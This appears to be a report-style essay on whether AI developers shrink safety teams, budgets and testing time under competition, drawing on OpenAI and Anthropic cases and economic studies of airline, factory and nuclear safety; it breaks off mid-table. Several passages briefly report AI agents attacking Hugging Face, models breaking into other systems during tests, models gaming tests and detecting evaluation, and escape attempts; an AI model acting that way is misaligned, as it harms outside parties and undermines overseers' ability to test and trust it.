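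Kokotajlo said the departures from OpenAI weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Leike said publicly that he left because the company had put products ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). A company can therefore lose safety staff quickly without dismissing anyone or deciding to spend less, by making the work less attractive and not replacing those who leave.

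Many of those who left stayed in the industry. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, followed in August. Such moves are a loss for the safety of OpenAI's models but not necessarily for AI safety as a whole. Six months later Schulman moved to Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, another safety leader, also went there after leaving OpenAI in November 2024. Others changed jobs within OpenAI, which reassigned Aleksander Mądry, then head of Preparedness, to AI reasoning in July 2024. Kokotajlo said some former Superalignment members had joined teams where they could continue similar projects.

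There is no overall count of departures for 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Heidecke, Achiam, ethics chief Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, all left in July and August. Several commercial executives left in the same period, and one of Axios' sources called the wider set of departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. These exits are better documented than Kokotajlo's total, but they are little help in estimating how many ordinary testers and researchers OpenAI had.

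### Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind

Other companies have broken up safety-related teams just as quickly. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product groups apply the company's responsible AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in an October 2022 reorganisation, mostly by transferring people, and laid off the rest five months later. In a recording the journalists obtained, a Microsoft vice-president told the team that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. This explanation is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure because the executive gave it to the people affected.

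However, Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people across the company worked on responsible AI, about a third of them full-time. A year later it reported over 400. A company can close a specialist team while the total number of people it counts as working on responsible AI rises, especially if that total includes people who spend only part of their time on the work.

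Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. As with OpenAI's Preparedness team, the staff stayed but no longer formed a separate group with its own manager.

Growth at Google DeepMind has been slower than any of these cuts. The leaders of its AGI safety team wrote in August 2024 that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and 37% so far in 2024. At 39% a year, a team that had lost half its members would need a little over two years to recover. This rate shows what a well-funded company achieved without a crisis, but it isn't an upper limit, because DeepMind may not have been hiring as fast as it could.

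### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. According to The Information and other outlets, he postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. He also encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving ChatGPT. A large developer can evidently start moving staff within about two weeks of a rival's release.

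None of these accounts mentions safety staff moving to ChatGPT. The projects Altman postponed were commercial, and later that month OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. The memo is therefore good evidence of how quickly OpenAI can respond to competition, but not evidence that the company took people away from safety work. Such transfers could still have happened without being reported.

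OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. The company said it had been developing the model for months, so the quick release doesn't show how much the transferred staff achieved. A programmer who knows the company's tools can be useful on a different product within days, so temporary transfers waste little working time. How much they harm the original team depends on whether the staff return when the emergency ends.

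### Why rebuilding takes longer

The commentator Alex Goryachev argues that an oversight team takes years to build and a single memo to dismantle. Economists have studied a milder version of the same asymmetry. The studies of labour adjustment that Hamermesh and Pfann reviewed include models in which hiring and firing have different costs. In place of the symmetric formula with one constant, a firm might face

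$$C = k_h(\Delta L)^2 \text{ when staff rises}, \qquad C = k_f(\Delta L)^2 \text{ when staff falls.}$$

If $k_h$ is four times $k_f$, hiring five people costs as much as losing ten, so the firm will tend to cut staff in larger steps than it adds them. The reverse can be true in countries or occupations where dismissal is expensive. Losing AI safety staff probably costs a firm little, since many resign or accept a transfer.

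Hamermesh and Pfann also separate the cost of changing the number of workers from the cost of changing which workers a firm has. A team that loses ten people and hires ten others ends the year at the same size, but it has paid to recruit and train ten people and lost the experience of those who left.

In a hypothetical example, a safety team of 40 loses 20 people in one quarter and then gains a net 4 at the end of each following quarter. It takes five quarters to replace the people it lost in one. Over those five quarters the team is short by 20, 16, 12, 8 and then 4 people, which adds up to 60 person-quarters of lost work, or 15 person-years.

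Suppose each newcomer also needs two quarters to become useful. The team then takes seven quarters to regain its old capacity, though its headcount recovers after five, and the loss rises to 100 person-quarters. If competition caused the same cut every two years, the team would average 32.5 people over each cycle, even if newcomers were useful at once. Anyone who checked the headcount only at the end of each cycle would see a full team of 40.

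Money can shorten this only up to a point. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool compared assets that a firm has to build up over time and can't simply buy, such as a reputation or expertise, to the water in a bathtub. A firm can change the flow from the tap immediately, but the level takes time to rise, and some water keeps leaking out. They also argued that doing the same work in half the time takes more than twice the effort or gives a worse result, which they called time compression diseconomies. Their example was a business student who can't learn two years of material in one year by studying twice as hard.

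Another of their ideas is that a firm with a large stock of an asset can often add to it more easily. This suggests that deep cuts do more damage than their size implies. Suppose existing members have to train newcomers, so a team can take in only one newcomer per quarter for every five members. A team cut from 40 people to 20 would need about four quarters to return to full size, while one cut to 5 would need about twelve, even with unlimited money for salaries.

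### Specialists, knowledge and trust

Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and developers often hire them from each other, which leaves the previous employer with a gap to fill. OpenAI recruited Scandinaro from Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI researchers had founded and that had later hired Leike and Schulman. A single vacancy can still be filled quickly. OpenAI filled the Preparedness job within about two months of advertising it, when Scandinaro arrived in February. Candela had left the post roughly ten months earlier, but OpenAI may not have been trying to fill it for most of that time.

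Companies can't replace some of what departing staff knew by hiring from outside. A tester who has worked on several generations of a company's models remembers which tests were falsely reassuring and what the company promised about those models. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so scattered across the company that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. When records are that poor, much of what staff know is lost when they leave. The first members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, set up in May 2024, included five specialists and research leaders. By April 2025, three of them, Mądry, Weng and Schulman, had left OpenAI or moved to other work.

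Trust is harder to measure, but it affects which staff stay and what they are willing to report. In September 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI dismissed them a week after the first meetings about their phones. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled.

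Balesni and Korbak had co-led a paper on monitoring the written reasoning that AI models produce as they work, and Korbak had helped outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack. Their skills were relevant to the monitoring that OpenAI was expanding at the time. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI's staff may disagree. But if he is right, the dismissals deprived OpenAI of three people's work and will also lead their remaining colleagues to report fewer problems.

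Researchers' beliefs about the company's direction also matter. When asked why so many safety researchers had left, Altman said his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. A researcher who shares the views of those who left may want more than a high salary before joining. The company could offer guaranteed compute or freedom to publish, but a promise of compute would probably persuade fewer people after the Superalignment team's experience.

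### Where existing staff can fill the gap

Rebuilding a team can be quick, most clearly when its members never left the company. OpenAI transferred the seven members of Mission Alignment instead of dismissing them, so it could in principle have re-formed the team quickly by transferring them back. That gets harder as they settle into new projects or resign. Existing staff can also step into leadership posts at once, as Jain did when Heidecke left. After OpenAI reassigned Mądry in 2024, Candela took over Preparedness and a colleague, Tejal Patwardhan, began running it day to day.

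Engineering gaps can also close quickly. About a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had strengthened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it paged research staff as well as the safety and security teams. This suggests that a company with many capable engineers can improve some safeguards in weeks, without waiting to recruit specialists. But OpenAI already had some monitoring to build on, and it didn't say how many people it had reassigned.

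The work was also unfinished on 18 August, when a significant number of research tasks involving Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, were still on hold until engineers had moved them to safer systems. Most of the changes the company described required skills that are common in large software companies, such as isolating networks and collecting security logs. But few network engineers have the experience to judge whether a model is hiding its intentions, or whether a test would reveal that it was. If AI systems take over more of the research, shortages of specialists may matter less, but the company would still need people who can tell whether the results are right.

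How easily a company can reverse a safety cut depends mostly on the type of work and on whether the staff are still there. A company can probably restore its sandboxes and monitoring tools within weeks or months by reassigning engineers. If half of its alignment researchers have gone to rivals, rebuilding the team may take a year or more, and a higher budget will shorten that only somewhat.

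## Do safety budgets follow profits?

Rebuilding a safety team or running more tests costs money, so safety budgets might rise and fall with profits. Outsiders can't check this for AI developers, because no frontier developer appears to publish its annual safety spending. Economists have looked for a link between finances and safety in airlines, factories and nuclear plants, where regulators have collected accident records for decades. Their results suggest that a shortage of money can make a company less safe, but also that rich companies can neglect safety and companies facing competition can improve it.

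### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The table compares these figures with those for 2025, which Reuters took from an earlier draft and Business Standard published in *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
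|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Operating expenses | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.5 |
| Compute and infrastructure (part of the above) | 7.3 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Operating loss | 8.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Safety research | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of that reflects the rising value of notes that convert into shares, so the operating result is a better guide to what the company can afford. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), that result swung from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The main reasons were $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

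Anthropic gave no figure for safety research in the draft that Reuters saw in September, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Press accounts of the public versions don't mention one either. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) lists the blanks that remained after the November amendment, such as the share price and the latest revenue run-rate, none of which concerns safety.

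The closest category to safety spending is research and development (R&D). Tom's Hardware calculates that R&D spending grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while revenue grew 14-fold. Most of this spending is on compute for training and research, so a company could increase it fivefold without running any more safety tests.

In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. But it also said of reliable and secure AI that "the market will reward it", according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. Both statements can be true if the reward comes later than the cost. In that case, a manager who needs to save money this quarter will find it easier to postpone safety research than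 work for paying customers.

### One week in July

Anthropic has published one measure of its safety effort outside the prospectus. In a September 2026 blog post, it said that safety received 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development during a sample week in July. Safety's share was 12% for the part of that work that AI systems drove.

Spending on safety compute in the first half of 2026 can be roughly estimated at $356 million, which is 6% of the $5.93 billion or more that Tom's Hardware estimated for training, research and internal use. This assumes that the July week was typical of the previous six months and that both sources define research in the same way. It also leaves out salaries. Business Today overstated safety's share by reporting it as 6% of Anthropic's computing power. Since training, research and internal use took about two thirds of the total, safety's share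 of all compute would be nearer 4%.

July 2026 may not have been typical. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But one week, even a typical one, couldn't show whether safety spending follows profits. Anthropic would have to publish the same measure every quarter, including quarters when it made an operating loss or lost ground to a rival.

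### Why the other sums don't add up to a budget

AI developers have announced many other sums as safety funding. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced a research fund of more than $10 million, partly from philanthropists. In December 2023 OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme for outside research on controlling superhuman AI. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, said it would commit $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", but did not say how much would go to each.

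Other sums have even less to do with the safety of frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had spent more than $20 billion on safety and security since 2016, but much of that presumably went on policing Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That research may be valuable, but it doesn't test models for dangerous abilities, such as escaping a sandbox.

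Adding these amounts would produce a meaningless total. A grant is usually a one-off payment to outsiders that may cover several years, whereas a research budget pays for internal work every year. Security spending helps keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so a developer with no interest in safety would still pay for most of it. Filters and monitoring for customers may count as a cost of running the product. If the company also counts the chips that run them as safety compute, a combined total includes those chips twice.

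Some safety costs don't appear as spending. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement would cost Anthropic some of this revenue, although not every breach is a safety problem. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The delay may have cost far more than the engineers' salaries, but the company hasn't given a figure.

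Dario Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by listing choices of this kind, including aggressive filtering of biological information, the delay of a model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even if all of them were voluntary, they don't show whether the company would make the same choices in a bad year.

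### When companies run short of money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), by the economist Nancy Rose, is an early test of whether financial trouble makes companies less safe. Rose studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, adjusting for how much each airline flew and other differences between them. She used the previous year's margin because a crash can cause losses.

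Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents the following year. The average effect was modest, with roughly 5% fewer accidents when an airline's margin was five percentage points higher, and it was clearest among smaller carriers. An airline with 20 accidents per million flights would have about one more per million if its margin fell by five points.

Rose's correlation doesn't prove that low profits caused the accidents, because a badly run airline may both lose money and neglect maintenance. The overall accident rate of US airlines also kept falling after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, so increased competition didn't reverse the long-term improvement.

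Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw tested more directly whether a company's finances affect its safety in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They matched government injury records from individual American workplaces in the 2000s with the accounts of the listed companies that owned them. Injury rates rose when companies had more debt. They then looked at events that changed how much cash a company had for reasons unrelated to how well it ran its factories. In 2004, for example, Congress let American companies bring foreign profits home at a temporarily low tax rate. Injuries fell at companies that gained cash this way, and rose after events that reduced companies' cash.

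The tests use different kinds of events, so they don't give a single estimate of how many injuries follow from each lost dollar. But in all of them, injuries were more common when companies had less money, which makes bad management a less likely explanation than in Rose's study. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that higher injury rates went with a substantially lower company value. Some companies therefore probably cut safety spending because they needed the cash sooner, even though the cuts cost their shareholders more in the end.

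### When companies have a target to hit

A company can cut safety without being short of money. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared injuries at listed American companies with how closely each company's profits matched stock analysts' forecasts. Their injury records came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, and covered roughly the decade after 2002.

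Companies that met or narrowly beat the forecasts had injury rates about 12% higher than the other companies. About one in 24 of their workers was hurt or fell ill because of work each year, compared with about one in 27 at the other companies. The other companies included both those that missed their forecasts and those that beat them comfortably. If weak finances alone explained the injuries, the companies that missed should have had the highest rates.

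Caskey and Ozel linked the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in discretionary spending, such as training, which a manager can reduce without immediately reducing output. The link was weaker where unions were stronger and where a company's insurance premiums rose more steeply after claims. Managers seem to have taken fewer risks with safety when someone could object or when injuries quickly raised the company's costs. But the study found only a correlation, and a rush of orders could both overwork the staff and lift profits just above a forecast.

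*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), by Cohn, Wardlaw and Nicole Nestoriak, adds evidence about pressure from the stock market. Injury rates fell by more than a tenth when private equity firms bought listed companies, even though buyouts usually add debt, which should have made injuries more common according to the 2016 results. One possible explanation is that the new owners cared less about quarterly forecasts and more about what the company would be worth in several years.

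### Nuclear plants after market reform

The nuclear industry is a good test of whether competition makes companies cut safety. For most of the twentieth century, American utilities sold electricity at prices that regulators set to cover their costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold or transferred 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. These companies earned the market price and could keep whatever they saved, so critics feared they would skimp on safety.

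Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that switched owners with the change at those that didn't:

$$\text{effect} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}})$$

Here $S$ is the average number of safety events at the sold reactors and $U$ is the average at the unsold ones. Suppose that events fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.6 at the unsold ones. The estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of 0.1 events a year, because 0.4 of the 0.5 fall also occurred at the unsold reactors.

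Hausman applied the method to several measures, including events that could start an accident, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious enforcement actions by the regulator. She found no evidence that safety had deteriorated after the sales, and some measures improved. The new owners were also running the plants more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation had raised the reactors' output by about 10%, mostly because outages became shorter and less frequent.

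The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner that depends on the market price has a strong incentive to prevent faults that would take it offline. The buyers also tended to be specialists that ran several reactors, and their experience may have mattered as much as the incentive.

Hausman's results deserve as much weight as the injury studies. Her comparison group makes her design stronger than Rose's, and nuclear power is more like frontier AI than most factories are, because its worst possible accident is much more serious than its everyday ones. But none of the reactors had a meltdown, so she could only measure smaller events. Her data can't rule out that the new owners became better at avoiding ordinary faults while taking slightly more risk of a disaster.

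### How budget cuts reached the Texas City refinery

Inquiries into single accidents can show what statistical studies leave out, such as which jobs a company cut and who objected. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board published its findings on the accident in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

The pressure began in the 1990s, when Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, reduced spending there. In 1999, after merging with Amoco, BP set its refineries a target of cutting fixed costs by 25%. Managers at each refinery had to decide what to cut, and they could cut training and maintenance because a plant could run for a while without them. The training department at this refinery eventually shrank from 28 people to eight. BP also combined two control-room jobs, leaving one operator in charge of three processing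 units.

Another decision concerned a tall stack that released excess hydrocarbons into the open air. In 2002, BP considered connecting it to a flare, a safer system that burns off such gases, but chose a cheaper option. None of this had an immediate effect that managers could see. They watched the rate of ordinary injuries, such as falls and cuts, which was low but had little to do with the risk of an explosion.

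BP had plenty of warnings. An internal review in 2002 found the refinery in poor condition, several workers died there in 2004, and in early 2005 consultants reported that staff were unusually afraid of a catastrophe. BP had meanwhile asked its refineries for another 25% cut for 2005.

On the day of the explosion, operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. Some of them had worked 12-hour shifts every day for about a month. They overfilled a tower while faulty instruments showed the wrong liquid level. Liquid poured out of the stack, and the vapour ignited near trailers where contractors were meeting. The explosion can't be blamed on a single budget cut, because the cheaper design, smaller control-room staff, weaker training and neglected instruments all contributed.

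The explosion came almost six years after the 1999 target, so an observer who checked the refinery in 2001 might well have concluded that the cuts were harmless. BP made record profits in 2004, the year it asked for the second cut, so its spending on the refinery's safety didn't follow its profits.

### What carries over to AI developers

Anthropic's finances look more like BP's than a struggling airline's. It had about $132 billion in cash and investments and $6.2 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The cash shortages in Cohn and Wardlaw's study are a better guide to smaller developers that depend on their next funding round. They could also become relevant to Anthropic if its revenue drops, because its compute contracts would then resemble debt. About $69.8 billion of those commitments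 falls due in the 12 months after September.

A company like Anthropic wouldn't save much money by cutting safety staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Dismissing 50 safety researchers who cost $1 million a year each would save $50 million, or about 0.14% of its revenue. Safety research mainly uses chips and researchers that the company could use for something else. The estimated $356 million of safety compute in the first half of 2026 might have brought in as much as $2.4 billion if Anthropic had used it to serve customers at the average return, though extra capacity probably earns less. Even so, when demand is booming, a company has more reason to cut safety than the budget alone would suggest, even if it isn't losing money.

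The study by Caskey and Ozel becomes more relevant when a developer sells shares to the public. Safety research is discretionary spending in their sense, because the product keeps working without it. On Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, one percentage point of profit margin is $163 million, nearly half the estimated cost of its safety compute for the same period. But investors in a company growing this fast may care more about revenue than margins. Anthropic told them in the September draft that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. An AI developer may therefore face the same pressure to meet a release date that other public companies face to meet a profit forecast.

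The nuclear results depend on conditions that AI developers don't fully share. A faulty reactor stops earning money, but a model with a hidden flaw can keep earning until someone discovers it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every plant who can see whether maintenance is slipping. The outside assessors at OpenAI have only just started work and have no stated mandate to look at budgets.

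More of the harm from AI may also fall on outsiders. An airline loses its own plane and passengers in a crash, and an employer with many injuries pays higher insurance premiums. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the immediate victim was another company. Lawsuits and lost customers can shift some of the cost back to the developer, but not all of it in the worst cases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Developers would then lack one of the restraints in Caskey and Ozel's study, an insurance bill that rises when safety gets worse.

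The delay between a safety cut and its effects could be shorter than at Texas City. Pipes corrode over years, but developers release new models every few months, and a gap in monitoring can matter the next time someone runs a test. Neglecting research may take longer to cause harm, because nobody needs the missing results until models become capable enough. As at Texas City, the usual safety metrics could look good in the meantime. A chatbot might give fewer offensive answers each year while its developer falls behind on tests for rare but much more serious behaviour.

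Accident statistics won't show for a long time whether safety cuts lead to more accidents. Suppose that each developer has one serious incident a year on average, and that a safety cut raises this by 12%, the difference that Caskey and Ozel found. Detecting the change with a standard statistical test would take about 1,150 years of one developer's records with the cut and as many without it. Five developers would need more than four centuries to produce that much data. Smaller and more frequent events, such as blocked escape attempts, would give an answer sooner if developers counted them in the same way and published the totals. Until they do, outsiders will learn more from developers' spending and testing practices than from their accident counts.

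## Do testing time and written safety rules give way when a rival moves ahead?

A company can shorten its safety testing by launching earlier, without dismissing anyone or reassigning chips. Testers who get a week where they once had months may have become much faster, or they may be checking less. Companies write safety rules partly to keep themselves from checking less when they are in a hurry, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their rules since early 2025 so that some requirements depend on what competitors do.

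### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people told the newspaper that safety staff felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The Decoder reported that the company had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began (*OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*).

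The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* also reports that a member of the Preparedness team described the timing as "squeezed". Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so a week may have been enough for that model. But testing protects people only if a bad result can still delay the release, and the party invitations suggest managers were already counting on a pass.

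The case is good evidence that a deadline cut testing short, but weaker evidence that the deadline was a response to competition. A company may want to launch in May for many reasons, and the reports don't link the date to a particular rival.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called the change "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Many outlets repeated the story, but it comes from one newspaper. METR, an outside organisation that tests models, separately said it had "relatively little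 time" with OpenAI's o3 model, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

Johannes Heidecke, who was then responsible for preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", The Decoder reports. Under the revised Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published four days after the Financial Times story, every covered model goes through automated tests. These measure proxies for a dangerous ability, with a warning score set in advance. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model, check whether the automated results are right. OpenAI runs these periodically or when its internal advisory group asks for them, so it can release a model without one.

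Automation could account for much of the time saved. GPT-4's six months presumably included designing some tests for the first time, which nobody has to repeat for each new model. But cutting 26 weeks to one through automation alone would require automating at least 96% of the original work, even if the automated part took no time. Interviews with experts and laboratory studies are hard to speed up that much.

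Shorter testing matters most for rare flaws. If testers find a certain kind of flaw at an average rate of $r$ per week, their chance of finding at least one in $t$ weeks is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}.$$

Suppose testers find a problem every ten weeks on average. They have a 93% chance of finding at least one in 26 weeks, but only about 10% in one week. If automation made the search ten times faster, the chance in one week would rise to 63%. The search would have to be 26 times faster to give a 93% chance in one week.

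OpenAI could show whether it had become more efficient by publishing the staff hours, compute and number of tests for successive models. It would be better still to plant known flaws in a model and compare how many the short and long procedures catch. Outside testers could also spend several months on a model after its release and report what the quick tests had missed. Without such evidence, the most telling detail in the Financial Times report is that resources fell along with time. A company that had replaced people with automated tests would need fewer staff hours, but probably at least as much compute as before. But the sources may have seen only part of the testing, and they would most easily miss the automated part.

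Competition is a plausible cause of the shorter tests, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that testers had less time. The press accounts describe a race with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI wrote that a "faster cadence of model deployment" required tests that could keep up, but it attributed that cadence to technical advances that let it improve models with less training. Those advances would have allowed quicker releases even without a close rival.

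Anthropic also changed its rules on testing, for different stated reasons. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, according to its own history of the policy (2026). It had finished its latest round three days late, and said a longer interval would avoid rushed work. The same revision dropped a rule about using 1% of compute to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, because, Anthropic said, such specific methods can become outdated. There is no direct evidence that competition caused either change, but both gave the company more freedom over how much testing it did and when.

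### Outside testers in 2026

Outside testers were under similar strain by July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some report getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Several testers often share a single connection to the model, and its usage is capped, so they can't make up for lost time by running more tests at once.

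Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a tougher version of one hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws. At $50,000 to $100,000 each, a set of 50 would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, excluding compute. Models have also started to cheat on tests and to recognise when they are being tested, so the same result takes more work to interpret than it did for GPT-4.

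Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to the fact that companies let outsiders in voluntarily. Testers have to "stay on their good side", so they can't easily demand another month. Axios blames both the pace of releases and the cost of compute. Competition drives at least some of that pace, but a developer short of chips might ration access even if it had no rivals.

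Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a dangerous model could do harm before its release. That would also make testing harder to cut short, since the work would no longer all fall in the last days before a launch. Testing time can also increase. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

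### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also covers what happens if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. In that case OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for the same kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, and then meet three conditions:

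- it judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the adjustment publicly;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards, even for Critical models, but not abandon them. Fortune (2025) interpreted it more broadly, to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

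The first condition protects less than it seems to. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 3%, and four other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.3 percentage points. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the chance to 4.2%. The third condition limits how far this can go. If two developers with the same clause start with equal safeguards, neither can use the clause to relax its safeguards first, and a developer that follows a careless rival must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But if a third company has weaker safeguards and no such clause, both could relax theirs towards its level.

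Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to say publicly when this factor changes an ordinary decision. A careless rival could therefore make a marginal case easier to approve without OpenAI invoking the clause.

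The clause still appears to be in force. When OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). According to eWeek, OpenAI was preparing a new version in August. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026, still linked to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI does not seem to have replaced that version by late November.

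OpenAI clearly had competitors in mind when it wrote the clause, but there is little evidence that a particular rival's release prompted it, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced using it. The clause is better evidence that OpenAI wants the option to cut safety measures than that it has cut them.

### What Anthropic changed in its pause pledge

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (as quoted by PC Gamer) if its safety measures fell behind. The pledge applied regardless of what competitors did.

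Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to alone. The two can differ greatly, as they do for models that could help skilled teams create new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that all developers of such models have security that would probably need to resist even well-resourced attackers. By itself, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

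Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delays in some situations that depend on its competitors. These situations involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic then defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
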